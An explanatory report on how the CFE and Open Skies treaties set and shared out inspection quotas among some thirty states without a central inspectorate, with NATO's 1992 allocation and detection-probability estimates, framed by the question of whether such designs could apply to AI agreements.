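# Group inspection quotas in the CFE and Open Skies treaties, and whether they could work for AI

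## Inspecting a treaty without a central inspectorate

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (the CFE Treaty) and the Treaty on Open Skies are arms control agreements from the end of the Cold War. Members of NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact signed the CFE Treaty in 1990 to cap the number of tanks, artillery pieces and other heavy weapons in Europe. The Open Skies Treaty of 1992 allowed the parties to photograph one another's territory from unarmed aircraft. About thirty states took part in each treaty. Neither treaty set up a central inspectorate, meaning a standing international body whose own staff carry out inspections, and the states did the checking themselves. Both treaties used a group quota design, in which the treaty fixed the number of inspections or flights that a state had to accept and the states then shared out the right to carry them out, largely within groups.

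Mutual inspection gets harder as more states join, partly because the number of pairs grows quickly. Two states form one pair, while 30 states form 435 (30 × 29 ÷ 2). If each of the 30 inspected every other state once a year, there would be 870 inspections, and every state would host 29 of them however little it had to inspect. *Verification of the CFE Treaty* (Koulik and Kokoski, 1991) lists the military units and sites with treaty-limited weapons that each party declared in February 1991. Germany had 470, Luxembourg two and Iceland none, yet Iceland would still host 29 inspections a year. In larger states, inspectors from several countries would count the same tanks while other barracks went unvisited.

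A central inspectorate cuts the 435 relationships to 30, one between each state and the inspectorate. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) adds that governments find it harder to dismiss a neutral secretariat's findings as politically motivated. In return, governments must admit an international body's staff to their military sites and let that body judge what its staff saw there. A government that sends its own officers keeps the evidence and draws its own conclusions, which matters a good deal if it needs to know whether a neighbour is preparing to attack.

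Andersson Sundén and colleagues sort the treaties of 1959 to 2015 by who supplies the inspectors, and find three models. In party-on-party inspection, states inspect each other. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 between the United States and the Soviet Union worked this way: thirty American inspectors lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia for thirteen years and watched what left the gate, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Other treaties create a new body for the purpose. The Chemical Weapons Convention has the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague, which fields about 100 international civil servants. Or the parties can delegate the work to an organisation that already exists, as the states in the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty did with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957. The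 CFE and Open Skies treaties both used party-on-party inspection, which is almost universal in two-party treaties but accounts for only about half of the arrangements in larger ones, according to Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues (2026), in *Who Watches?*

People who design agreements on artificial intelligence face the same choice about whether to rely on a central inspectorate. Under the draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), the United States and China would each run an independent verification effort. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) treats IAEA-style inspection by an international agency as a long-term goal. Group quotas interest these designers because they let some thirty states inspect one another without first building such an agency.

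### The two treaties

Talks on the CFE Treaty opened in Vienna on 9 March 1989 among 23 states, sixteen from NATO and seven from the Warsaw Pact. German unification in October 1990 removed East Germany from the list, and the remaining 22 signed in Paris on 19 November 1990. The treaty covered the land from the Atlantic to the Ural Mountains, more than 6 million square kilometres. In this area, each alliance could keep 20,000 battle tanks, 30,000 armoured combat vehicles, 20,000 artillery pieces, 6,800 combat aircraft and 2,000 attack helicopters, five categories known as treaty-limited equipment. The *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE)* (1990) also limited any single state to roughly a third of the two alliances' combined total, or 13,300 tanks. The aim was to make a surprise attack or a large offensive impossible. The Soviet Union and its allies started with more weapons,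 so they had more to destroy.

The number of parties grew only because two member states broke up. When the Soviet Union collapsed at the end of 1991, eight successor states with territory in the treaty area took over its obligations, bringing the total to 29: Russia, Ukraine, Belarus, Moldova, Georgia, Armenia, Azerbaijan and Kazakhstan. Czechoslovakia's split in 1993 raised it to 30. *The Treaty and the Mission*, a chapter of the official US history of the inspections, records that 29 states began applying the treaty provisionally in July 1992. It formally entered into force on 9 November 1992, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI). Sources that say July are counting from the provisional start. The treaty has since lost most of its force. Russia's withdrawal took effect on 7 November 2023, and the NATO members suspended their participation a month later.

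President Eisenhower proposed an early version of Open Skies in 1955, under which the United States and the Soviet Union would allow each other's reconnaissance aircraft overhead. Moscow refused, calling it a licence to spy. President George H. W. Bush revived the idea in May 1989, and NATO and the Warsaw Pact began negotiating in February 1990. The CFE negotiators failed to agree on aerial inspection and left it for later talks. Open Skies limits no weapons. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Open Skies Treaty at a Glance*, a party may fly over the whole of another party's territory at 72 hours' notice or a little more, with cameras and other sensors good enough to identify tanks and artillery, and the state below may not close off any area.

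The parties signed the Open Skies Treaty in Helsinki on 24 March 1992, but it did not enter into force until 1 January 2002. The Government of Canada's record of ratifications, *Treaty on Open Skies, Helsinki, 24 March 1992*, shows that Russia and Belarus ratified only in November 2001, which explains most of the delay. All 27 initial signatories except Kyrgyzstan eventually ratified, and eight more European states joined between 2002 and 2005, bringing membership to a peak of 34. The United States left in November 2020 and Russia in December 2021, leaving 32.

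The parties to each treaty take their disputes to a consultative body in Vienna, the Joint Consultative Group for the CFE Treaty and the Open Skies Consultative Commission for Open Skies. Neither body has inspectors, and both decide by consensus, so an accused state can block a finding against itself.

### Three options in the CFE talks

Koulik and Kokoski describe three options for on-site inspection that politicians and experts debated while the CFE talks were under way.

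- A purely bloc-to-bloc system. NATO and the Warsaw Pact would each have a verification body, and inspection teams, whether from one country or several, would answer to it.
- A multilateral agency under the Conference on Security and Cooperation in Europe (CSCE), a forum of 35 states that also included neutral countries. An office of the conference would coordinate verification for everyone.
- National inspections within a bloc-to-bloc framework. Each state would send and command its own inspectors, but the rights to inspect would run from one bloc to the other.

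The negotiators chose the last of these. No single document explains why, so the reasons have to be inferred from what governments wanted and refused at the time.

Joint control of inspections by an alliance had little support even inside NATO. In December 1989 James Baker, the US secretary of state, proposed a NATO Arms Control Verification Staff, which would have coordinated inspections and helped individual governments while leaving verification a national responsibility. Several allies rejected it, mainly because they feared American views would dominate. Allies that would not accept a coordinating staff were unlikely to put their inspectors under a common command. France also disliked the language of blocs. It had stayed out of earlier force reduction talks in the 1970s because it thought they would harden Europe's division into two camps, and according to the US Senate's report on the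 treaty, *Inspections and Verification*, NATO's opening position referred to "groups" rather than alliances to accommodate France. The Warsaw Pact could not have provided a common command for long either, because it was breaking up. Hungary's parliament voted in June 1990 to begin negotiating its withdrawal.

In June 1986 the Warsaw Pact's "Budapest Appeal" for arms cuts allowed for on-site inspection by an international commission made up of NATO, Warsaw Pact and neutral countries. But the CSCE was a series of conferences with almost no permanent staff. Its members agreed to set up a small secretariat and a conflict prevention centre only in November 1990, at the Paris summit where the CFE Treaty was signed, so an inspectorate would have had to start from nothing. Speed and discretion were also concerns. For challenge inspections of undeclared sites, the most sensitive kind, the treaty has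 the inspecting state notify the other directly, without going through an international body or having to justify the request. Koulik and Kokoski think this appropriate given how much such an inspection can matter to a state's security.

Most governments wanted to send their own inspectors. In 1990 only the United States and the Soviet Union had military imaging satellites sharp enough to pick out a tank, so on-site inspection was the only substantial means of checking for the other twenty signatories. The Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, predicted during the talks that each NATO ally would insist on participating fully in monitoring and on setting its own limits to how intrusive inspection could be. The end of the negotiation reinforced the desire for national inspectors. Lynn Hansen, for the United States, and his Soviet counterpart wrote the last parts of the inspection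 rules alone in a New York hotel room. The official US history recounts in *Ambassador Grinevsky on Soviet Negotiations* that many of the other signatories thought the superpowers were settling too much between themselves, and that the European states began to meet on their own.

The bloc framework survived for practical reasons. The weapons limits applied to each side as a whole, so it made sense for each side to check the other. Soviet troops were also still leaving Eastern Europe, and Poland, Hungary, Czechoslovakia, Romania and Bulgaria didn't want to delay the withdrawal. They took independent positions in the negotiations but accepted bloc limits in the final text for that reason.

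Inspecting without a central inspectorate was expensive. Every state that wanted to inspect needed its own trained people, and Koulik and Kokoski list cost and manpower among the drawbacks. Britain planned a unit of 270 people, France one of 140, and Germany one that would grow to 390. Together that is 800 people, while the chemical weapons body uses about a hundred for the whole world. This comparison somewhat overstates the central inspectorate's advantage, because the national units also escorted foreign inspectors and the British and German units worked on other agreements. Each inspecting state also kept and analysed its own results, so thirty states could form separate opinions about the same army. Each decided whether to share its results, even with allies, and whether to raise a suspected violation in the Joint Consultative Group.

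### Groups, passive quotas and active quotas

The CFE Treaty divided its members into two "groups of States Parties", each treated as one side. The sixteen NATO members formed the Western group. The six remaining Warsaw Pact states formed the Eastern group, which grew to fourteen members after the Soviet Union and Czechoslovakia broke up. Of the 435 possible pairs among these thirty states, 224 were between the groups and 211 were within them. The treaty focused inspections on the 224 pairs between the groups, and states could inspect members of their own group only up to a small annual limit.

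The *Protocol on Inspection*, the part of the CFE Treaty with the detailed rules, defines two quotas that governed how often states inspected each other. A state's passive quota is the number of inspections it must accept in a set period, and its active quota is the number it may carry out. The passive quota was a percentage of the state's declared military units and sites, which varied with the phase of the treaty. The members of each group negotiated their active quotas among themselves, because the group alone decided how to divide its inspections.

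Suppose an eastern group has two members, A and B, and a western group has three, P, Q and R. The formula requires A to accept six inspections this year and B to accept four. If no state inspects members of its own group, the western states have ten inspections to share, and they might agree on five for P, three for Q and two for R. A's passive quota, the number of inspections it must accept, is then six, and P's active quota, the number it may carry out, is five. A hosts six inspections however the western states divide the ten. If a fourth western state joins, A still hosts six, and P, Q and R must give the newcomer some of their inspections.

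The *Treaty on Open Skies* uses the same two terms for observation flights. A state's passive quota is the number of flights it must accept over its territory, and its active quota is the number it may conduct over others. The passive quota depends loosely on the country's size, and the Consultative Commission in Vienna, where every party is represented, distributes the active quotas.

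## How the CFE Treaty fixed the number of inspections

The CFE Treaty based the number of inspections a state had to accept, called its passive quota, on a count of its military units. Each state gave the others a list of its units and sites that held treaty-limited equipment, and updated the list every December. The quota was a fixed percentage of that list. Section II of the *Protocol on Inspection* sets the percentages and several limits on who could inspect whom and how often.

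### What counted as an object of verification

The treaty calls the units and sites on the list "objects of verification". Most of them were regiments, brigades or air wings. A battalion counted separately if it was independent or based away from its parent regiment. Storage sites, repair units, training establishments and military airfields also counted if they routinely held treaty-limited equipment. To count, an airfield needed at least six combat aircraft or helicopters operating from it regularly, and a training establishment needed a unit using at least 30 treaty-limited weapons, or more than 12 in a single category.

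Each object added the same amount to a state's quota, whether it was a regiment with 100 tanks or a storage site with ten. States had some control over their totals. According to the US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Inspection*, a state could choose to count battalions as part of their regiment if they were within 15 kilometres of each other or of the regiment's headquarters. A unit that gave up its last treaty-limited weapon no longer counted as an object. Many Soviet units did so in 1990, when Moscow moved equipment east of the Urals, outside the treaty area. Much of that equipment came from specialised support units, and the Soviet count fell from about 1,500 objects to fewer than 1,000.

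Some forces were not on the list even if they had tanks. *Inspections and Verification* names land-based naval forces, coastal defence troops and internal security forces. Other states could visit these only through a challenge inspection, which the host could refuse.

Koulik and Kokoski give the number of objects each state declared in February 1991. The table below shows those numbers and the resulting passive quotas for the treaty's first two periods, when the rates were 20 and 10 per cent.

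| State | Objects declared | Quota for first 120 days (20%) | Yearly quota during reductions (10%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium | 50 | 10 | 5 |
| Canada | 13 | 2 | 1 |
| Denmark | 64 | 12 | 6 |
| France | 236 | 47 | 23 |
| Germany | 470 | 94 | 47 |
| Greece | 61 | 12 | 6 |
| Iceland | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Italy | 190 | 38 | 19 |
| Luxembourg | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Netherlands | 88 | 17 | 8 |
| Norway | 59 | 11 | 5 |
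| Portugal | 28 | 5 | 2 |
| Spain | 94 | 18 | 9 |
| Turkey | 150 | 30 | 15 |
| United Kingdom | 225 | 45 | 22 |
| United States | 169 | 33 | 16 |
| **Western group** | **1,899** | **375** | **185** |
| Bulgaria | 93 | 18 | 9 |
| Czechoslovakia | 185 | 37 | 18 |
| Hungary | 58 | 11 | 5 |
| Poland | 134 | 26 | 13 |
| Romania | 127 | 25 | 12 |
| Soviet Union | 910 | 182 | 91 |
| **Eastern group** | **1,507** | **299** | **148** |

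The protocol does not say how to round fractions. The *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Inspection* argues for rounding down, because a state must accept a number of inspections "not to exceed" its quota. Twenty per cent of 104 objects is 20.8, and a 21st inspection would exceed that. Koulik and Kokoski apply the percentages to each group's total rather than to each state's, which gives 380 inspections in the West and 301 in the East for the first 120 days.

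The Soviet figures were never put into practice, because by the time inspections began each successor state was declaring its own objects. The 1991 numbers still best show how the formula worked, because both sides had them when they prepared for the first inspections.

### The passive quota in four periods

The percentage changed as the treaty moved from checking declarations to destroying weapons and then to routine monitoring.

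| Period | Length | Passive quota | Share of the quota open to challenge inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline validation | First 120 days | 20% of objects | Up to 15% |
| Reduction | Next three years | 10% of objects each year | Up to 15% |
| Residual level validation | Next 120 days | 20% of objects | Up to 15% |
| Residual | Rest of the treaty's life | 15% of objects each year | Up to 23% |

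The rate was 20 per cent in the first 120 days because inspectors had to check whether the declarations were accurate. It fell to 10 per cent during the reductions because inspectors could also watch weapons being destroyed, and those visits had no quota and could not be refused. It returned to 20 per cent when states had to show that they had reached their limits, and then settled at 15 per cent a year.

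With 910 objects, the Soviet Union would have hosted 182 inspections in the first 120 days and 91 in each of the next three years. That is 455 in 40 months, or one for every two objects. It would then have had to host another 182 to check the final levels and, if the number of objects had stayed the same, 136 a year after that.

Each challenge inspection counted against both the challenge quota and the main passive quota. The *Article-by-Article Analysis* gives the example of a country with 60 objects of its own and 40 belonging to foreign forces on its soil. In the first 120 days it must accept 20 inspections on its territory, of which up to three (15 per cent) may be challenge inspections. Inspecting states could use any unused part of the challenge quota on declared sites, so a host gained nothing by refusing challenges. A refused challenge did not count against the inspectors' quota,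 and they could immediately name another place to visit.

A state with declared objects had to accept at least one inspection of them a year, and a state with territory in the treaty area had to accept at least one challenge inspection a year. Luxembourg, with two objects, had to accept one declared site inspection, although 20 per cent of two is less than one. Iceland had no objects of its own and was subject only to the challenge inspection.

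The large numbers of foreign troops in Europe complicated the count. A state's passive quota was based on its own objects anywhere in the treaty area, including those in other countries, which is why the United States and Canada had quotas even though the treaty covered none of their territory. But the number of inspections on a state's own soil depended on all the objects there, whoever owned them. In another example from the *Article-by-Article Analysis*, Britain has 100 objects, 80 of them at home, and hosts ten belonging to an ally. Its passive quota in the first 120 days is 20, but only 18 inspections (20 per cent of 90) may take place in Britain, so using the whole quota requires inspecting two British units abroad. The rules also protected the visiting forces. If American units made up a quarter of the objects in Germany, they could receive no more than a quarter of the declared site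 inspections there, so Moscow could not use all its German inspections on the Americans.

### Caps on who inspected and how often

The passive quotas fixed how many inspections a state had to accept. The protocol made allocating those inspections "the responsibility solely of each group of States Parties", with only two limits. A state did not have to accept more than 50 per cent of its passive quota in a calendar year from any one other state, and no state could carry out more than five inspections a year of another member of its own group.

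The 50 per cent cap mattered mainly for the Soviet Union, which had about 60 per cent of the Eastern group's objects. Without the cap, it could have claimed most of the group's inspections of a single NATO country. When the Eastern states announced their active quotas for the first 120 days, the Soviet Union took 50 per cent of the group's total.

The negotiators left out a formula for a group's total active quota because they could not agree on one. In general, the total equalled the other group's passive quotas minus the inspections that the other group carried out on itself, a number nobody could know in advance. The Western states therefore treated their announced active quotas as statements of intent, and at first announced more inspections than the Eastern states had to accept. The passive quota had priority, so once a host had received its full number of inspections, a state with unused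 active quota could not inspect it. Koulik and Kokoski write that states could transfer parts of their active quotas to each other. The *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Inspection* finds no clause that allows transfers, but also none that stops a state from amending its announced quota, which has much the same effect as a transfer.

Other limits kept inspections from overwhelming the host. A site could receive only one team at a time. A country had to accept up to two teams at once, or 2 per cent of the inspections due on its territory in that period, whichever was greater. The limit was two for nearly every country, because 2 per cent exceeds two teams only when more than 100 inspections are due. For the Soviet Union, 2 per cent of 182 was 3.64, and the treaty did not specify whether to round that to three teams or four. If every team had spent the full 48 hours that the protocol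 allowed at a declared site, three teams could have completed only 180 inspections in 120 days, two short of the quota. No more than two teams could work at once in any one Soviet military district.

A team could stay in the country for 48 hours for its first inspection and 36 hours for each one after that, up to ten days in all. That was enough for six inspections if each took its full time, and a fast team could do more. Long trips saved money, because the inspecting state paid for travel to and from the host country and the host paid most costs after the team arrived. In 1992 Russian teams inspected ten American sites in two trips, according to *U.S. Baseline Inspection Operations*, a chapter of the official US history of the inspections.

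### The dispute over the formula

Whether to count units was one of the main disputes over verification in the CFE talks. NATO wanted the number of inspections to depend on a country's area and the amount of equipment there. The Warsaw Pact wanted to count military units, storage sites and training camps.

Houser (1990), in *Conventional Armed Forces in Europe*, a report for the US Department of Energy, reproduces the formula that NATO put forward in April 1990. It measured inspections in days, with one day being 24 hours that one team spent in the country. Every state would accept:

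- three days as a minimum;
- one day for every 100 combat aircraft and helicopters on its territory;
- one day for every 300 tanks, armoured combat vehicles and artillery pieces there; and
- one day for every 50,000 square kilometres of its territory in the treaty area.

Bulgaria is an example of the difference. In November 1990 it declared 6,900 tanks, armoured vehicles and artillery pieces and 431 combat aircraft and helicopters, and it covers about 111,000 square kilometres. NATO's formula gives 3 + 4 + 23 + 2, or 32 days. The draft let a team spend at most two days at each site, so Bulgaria would have had to accept at least 16 inspections in the baseline period and again every year afterwards. Under the final treaty, its 93 objects meant 18 inspections in the baseline period and nine a year during the reductions.

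The NATO formula favoured the West as a whole, because the Soviet Union and its allies had more weapons and much more land. Warsaw Pact representatives complained that it would give the West 900 inspection days a year and the East only 400. Independent estimates were about 800 inspections a year in the East and 350 in the West. Soviet officers also objected to the scale, calculating that five Western teams a day, each visiting two or three objects, could inspect between 1,200 and 1,800 objects in the Soviet Union in the first 120 days, which was more than the country turned out to have.

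NATO officials replied that counting units would distort the quotas, since some states had many sites with few weapons and others had a few sites with many. This is a fair criticism of the rule the treaty adopted. Counting units also reversed the balance of inspections between the two groups. The Western group had 1,899 objects and the Eastern group had 1,507, so the West had to accept more inspections, although the treaty required much larger cuts in the East.

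The two sides adopted the Warsaw Pact's unit of measurement but set higher percentages than Moscow had first offered. Oleg Grinevsky, who led the Soviet delegation, said Soviet experts estimated that inspecting 7 or 8 per cent of the objects would be enough. To meet NATO's concerns, he proposed up to 15 per cent in the baseline period, 10 per cent during the reductions, 15 per cent after them and up to 10 per cent a year from then on. The final figures for these four periods were 20, 10, 20 and 15 per cent. Koulik and Kokoski judge the outcome closer to the Soviet position than to NATO's, and point out that the Western European Union, a defence organisation of West European states, had considered 10 per cent a year sufficient.

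A practical argument for the unit count was that each inspection under the treaty was a visit to one object, so with a quota in objects both sides knew exactly how many visits to expect. A quota in days left open how many sites a team would see, and the Soviet officers' estimate shows how much that number could vary.

### The chance of finding a violation

Even a 20 per cent quota left four out of five objects unvisited. Whether that was enough depended on several decisions that Strait and Sicherman (2008) set out in *Quotas for CFE Treaty declared site inspections for baseline validation*, a study written before the treaty was finished. Governments had to decide what chance they would accept of missing a violation and of falsely accusing the other side. They also had to decide how large a violation would be militarily significant, how much intrusion to accept in return for better verification,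 and how far to rely on their allies' inspections.

Koulik and Kokoski use a simple model to estimate the chance of detection. Suppose that a proportion *p* of the sites hold more weapons than they should and that inspectors choose sites at random. The chance that one inspection finds nothing wrong is 1 − *p*. The chance that *n* inspections all find nothing wrong is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The chance that at least one inspection finds a violation is therefore:

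1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

The table shows their results for three levels of cheating.

| Share of sites in violation | 1 inspection | 5 inspections | 10 inspections | 20 inspections | 40 inspections | 100 inspections | 200 inspections | 300 inspections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 5% | 10% | 18% | 33% | 63% | 87% | 95% |
| 10% | 10% | 41% | 65% | 88% | 99% | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% |
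| 20% | 20% | 67% | 89% | 99% | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% |

If one site in ten is in violation, 20 inspections have an 88 per cent chance of finding a violation. If only 1 per cent of sites are in violation, a small ally with five inspections has about a 5 per cent chance of finding one. By Koulik and Kokoski's count, the Western group could carry out 301 inspections in the baseline period. If it used 45 of them as challenge inspections, the remaining 256 inspections of declared sites would have about a 92 per cent chance of finding a violation. The small ally could reach that level of confidence only if it knew what the other allies had found.

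The formula assumes that each inspected site is chosen at random from the full list, so the same site can come up twice. This is roughly what would happen if fifteen or more governments chose sites at random without consulting one another. Of 256 visits to 1,507 sites, about 20 would be repeats. If the allies coordinated and never visited a site twice (sampling without replacement), the chance of detection would rise from 92 to 94 per cent, a small gain compared with the jump from 5 to 92 per cent that comes from combining results. Coordination matters more if governments don't choose at random, because several of them would probably pick the same well-known bases. NATO set up a committee to coordinate its members' inspections, but many governments were reluctant to hand over detailed plans.

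If inspectors visit 20 per cent of a state's objects without repeating any, each violating site has a one in five chance of a visit, so a state that cheats at one site has an 80 per cent chance of escaping. Its chance of escaping falls to about 33 per cent if it cheats at five sites (0.8 to the fifth power) and about 11 per cent at ten. The state's size hardly affects these odds. Hungary, with 58 objects and 11 inspections, could hide one violation about as easily as the Soviet Union could with 910 objects and 182 inspections. But Hungary would have to cheat at a much larger share of its sites to hide the same number of tanks.

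Koulik and Kokoski doubt that a state could hide a militarily significant force at 1 per cent of its sites. To exceed its limits by 10 per cent, it would have to keep about ten times the permitted number of weapons at each of those sites, which satellites or other means would detect. They think a violator would realistically have to use at least 10 to 20 per cent of its sites, and 20 to 40 coordinated inspections would then be practically certain to find a violation.

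The model assumes that equipment stays put, although units were often on the move, and that an inspector who visits a violating site always recognises the violation. It also covers only declared sites. Only a challenge inspection would catch a state that hid tanks in a forest, and inspectors would need other information to know where to look. Koulik and Kokoski recommend mixing random inspections with "cued" ones, where satellite images or other intelligence suggest the target. This mix makes better use of what a government already knows than random inspections alone, while still protecting it from being misled by bad intelligence.

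### The intra-group loophole

Inspections by members of a state's own group counted against its passive quota. In theory, a group could therefore use up its own quotas with friendly inspections and leave fewer for the other side. According to Houser, NATO tried to prevent this in its 1989 proposal, which barred states from inspecting members of their own alliance. The final treaty allowed inspections within a group, but each state could carry out no more than five a year in any other member state. Article XIV also forbids states to use these inspections to "elude" the aims of verification.

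Koulik and Kokoski estimated the size of the loophole. Each of the six Eastern states could receive five inspections a year from each of the other five, or 25 per state and 150 for the group. But 150 is more than the group's whole quota of 148 in a year of the reduction period. The estimate ignores that a state need not accept more inspections once it reaches its own passive quota, and most of the Eastern states had quotas well below 25.

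| State | Yearly quota during reductions | Most that its own group could use | Left for the Western group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulgaria | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Czechoslovakia | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| Hungary | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Poland | 13 | 13 | 0 |
| Romania | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Soviet Union | 91 | 25 | 66 |
| **Total** | **148** | **82** | **66** |

The real maximum was 82 of 148 inspections, or 55 per cent. This is still a large share, but the loophole did little to protect the Soviet Union, the country that NATO worried about most. Whatever its allies did, it would still have had to accept 66 inspections from the West each year. The five smaller states could have shut NATO out of their own territory, but only if they had all agreed to fill one another's quotas. The Soviet Union could not have filled those quotas alone, because the five-inspection limit and the 50 per cent cap together would have held it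 to 21 inspections of its allies a year.

The loophole was wider on the Western side. Each NATO member had fifteen partners in its group, and together they could inspect it up to 75 times a year. No member's yearly quota exceeded 47 during the reductions, so on paper the Western group could have used up all 185 of its inspections on its own members. Because the cap applied to each pair of states, it gave less protection as a group grew. When the Eastern group reached fourteen members in 1993, the most inspections a state could receive from its own side rose from 25 to 65.

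Neither group had much reason to go this far. Inspections of allies cost money and revealed nothing about the other group's forces. The other parties would also have easily noticed the pattern, since the host had to send them all a copy of every inspection notice. The "elude" clause gave them grounds to complain to the Joint Consultative Group, although that body could act only by consensus. Some Eastern states did inspect one another in the 1990s, but by then they had their own reasons for wanting to see each other's forces.

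### What inspectors could see and what hosts could shield

The host was told at least 36 hours in advance which border crossing or airport the inspectors would arrive at, but not which site they would inspect. The inspectors named their first site between one and 16 hours after they arrived, and the host normally had to get them there within nine hours. The host could work out which sites lay near the point of entry, but it had only those nine hours to prepare a particular one.

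A team had up to nine inspectors, sometimes including people from other states, and could split into three groups. On arrival it received a diagram of the site, and within half an hour it chose the object to inspect. It could then go anywhere on the site except areas that belonged only to another object. Inspecting a second regiment at the same base counted as another inspection. The inspectors could bring binoculars, cameras, tape measures and laptops, and on sites of 20 square kilometres or more they could ask for a helicopter flight of up to an hour.

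Their task was to count the weapons and identify the types, and their access went no further than that. The protocol gave the host four main ways to protect everything else:

- An escort could keep inspectors out of any room or building whose doors were no more than two metres wide. A tank or combat aircraft doesn't fit through a door of that size. *U.S. Baseline Inspection Operations* calls this the most common restriction in 1992.
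- The host could cover sensitive items with a shroud, and could refuse to open containers that measured less than two metres in any dimension.
- Inspectors could look into a hardened aircraft shelter but needed permission to enter. If the host refused, they could demand that it bring any treaty-limited equipment outside.
- The host could declare a building, area or piece of equipment a "sensitive point" and delay, limit or refuse access. Hosts used this for communications centres and special weapons stores, and often for prisons.

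The two-metre rule required very little trust, because inspectors could check it with a tape measure. They had to rely more on the host's word for sensitive points, shrouds and closed containers. The escort had to declare whether there was any treaty-limited equipment inside and, if so, how much and of what type. It then had to show or declare that equipment and satisfy the inspectors that there was no more. Koulik and Kokoski thought the balance reasonable, but warned that a host that always used its strongest right of refusal would arouse suspicion and make cooperation harder.

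The host had more discretion over challenge inspections. The inspectors could choose any area of up to 65 square kilometres in which no two points were more than 16 kilometres apart, and the host had two hours to accept or refuse. If it refused, it had to give "all reasonable assurance" that the area contained no treaty-limited equipment. Shortly before the signing, the negotiators were considering areas of 100 square kilometres. In Germany, an area that large could have included the bases of several countries, and inspecting them could have used up too much of Germany's quota.

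The protocol also covered equipment that was away from its declared site. At the start of an inspection, the host had to explain any difference between the numbers on site and the latest notification. If weapons were missing, it had to give their temporary location, and if there were extra weapons, it had to say where they had come from. When the difference was more than 15 per cent, the team could go straight to the place the host had named and count there, although this used up another inspection.

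Before leaving the site, the inspectors wrote a standard report of what they had counted, and the escort could add comments before signing it. The inspecting and inspected states each kept a copy and could choose whether to share it. The report normally also went to the Joint Consultative Group, but nobody could publish the findings without the inspecting state's consent.

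## How NATO shared out its inspections in 1992

The CFE Treaty let each group divide its inspections as it liked. NATO's sixteen members had to agree on a division before the baseline period, the first 120 days of inspections, which ran from 17 July to 13 November 1992. They had 251 inspections to share. Their governments had been arguing since 1989 about how much of the inspection work to do jointly.

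### From a verification staff to a committee

James Baker had proposed a NATO verification staff in December 1989, but several allies rejected it because they feared American dominance. As Koulik and Kokoski point out, the United States had more experience of verifying arms treaties than any other member, so a joint staff would have relied heavily on whatever Washington chose to give it.

NATO's military planners had wanted an even larger organisation. In *Implementing a Conventional Forces Europe (CFE) Treaty*, Bach (1990), an American officer at the NATO Defense College, describes a draft plan for it from the alliance's military headquarters at Mons, Belgium. He thought the draft excellent but politically too ambitious. Member governments held that verification was legally a national responsibility, and France's objection to treating the talks as bloc to bloc made a joint role even harder.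 The disagreement slowed the planning and caused friction between Mons and NATO's political headquarters in Brussels.

The allies had experience running a joint force, since crews from eleven countries flew NATO's own fleet of radar aircraft. Officials considered fitting the planes with sensors to observe the ground, so they could help monitor the treaty. Some members preferred to keep monitoring under national control, and in 1991 the alliance still had no common position on the idea.

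By the spring of 1990 the planners had reduced their aims to three: a small staff to stop national inspection plans from clashing, a shared database, and a committee with a representative from each government. NATO's foreign ministers approved a modest version in Scotland that June, and it became the Verification Coordinating Committee (VCC). It had been undecided whether the new body should answer to national capitals or to the North Atlantic Council, NATO's top political body. According to NATO's *Verification Coordinating Committee (VCC)*, the committee reports to the Council, and its original task was to "oversee cooperation in inspection co-ordination and data management".

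The VCC decided how many inspections each ally would carry out, and its members argued hard over the numbers. It could not rule on whether a state had violated the treaty.

### The formula and the American share

The committee started from a simple rule, which Harahan and Kuhn (1996), in *On-site inspections under the CFE treaty*, the official US history, set out. An ally's share of the inspections in the East should match its share of the inspections that NATO had to accept:

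active quota = (the ally's passive quota ÷ NATO's total passive quota) × inspections available in the East

The United States had about 8 per cent of NATO's passive quota, so a proportional share of the 251 inspections would have been 20. The total of 251 was lower than the 301 that Koulik and Kokoski had calculated from the 1991 declarations, probably in part because the Soviet successor states had since made their own declarations and some Eastern states were using part of the quotas to inspect one another. NATO's members agreed not to inspect each other, according to the US Congress's auditor, GAO (1993).

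The February 1991 declarations give a rough idea of what the rule meant for other allies.

| Ally | Objects declared, February 1991 | Share of NATO's objects | Inspections under the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 470 | 24.7% | 62 |
| France | 236 | 12.4% | 31 |
| United Kingdom | 225 | 11.8% | 30 |
| United States | 169 | 8.9% | 22 |
| Spain | 94 | 4.9% | 12 |
| Norway | 59 | 3.1% | 8 |
| Portugal | 28 | 1.5% | 4 |
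| Canada | 13 | 0.7% | 2 |
| Luxembourg | 2 | 0.1% | 0 |
| Iceland | 0 | 0% | 0 |

The rule was fair in that the allies that had to host the most inspectors could send the most, but it took no account of how much an ally needed to know. Norway, which borders Russia, would have had eight inspections in the whole of the East because its army was small, while Germany would have had 62.

The United States objected that the number of its units in Europe was a poor measure of what it contributed to NATO. It also said it had already carried out inspections under the INF Treaty and had the money and transport to do many more. The European allies replied that the United States was one member out of sixteen, and that they wanted a part in checking on the security of their own continent. Harahan and Kuhn describe heated debate and "much haggling". The United States received 45 inspections, or 18 per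 cent of the total, which was more than twice what the formula gave it, and had to accept only 33 on its own forces.

The other fifteen allies had to give up about 25 inspections between them, roughly a ninth of what they would have had under the formula. Some did so willingly. A few had so little treaty-limited equipment that they never set up a verification agency, and did not want to train and pay for inspection teams. They gave their inspections to the United States on condition that their own inspectors could join the American teams.

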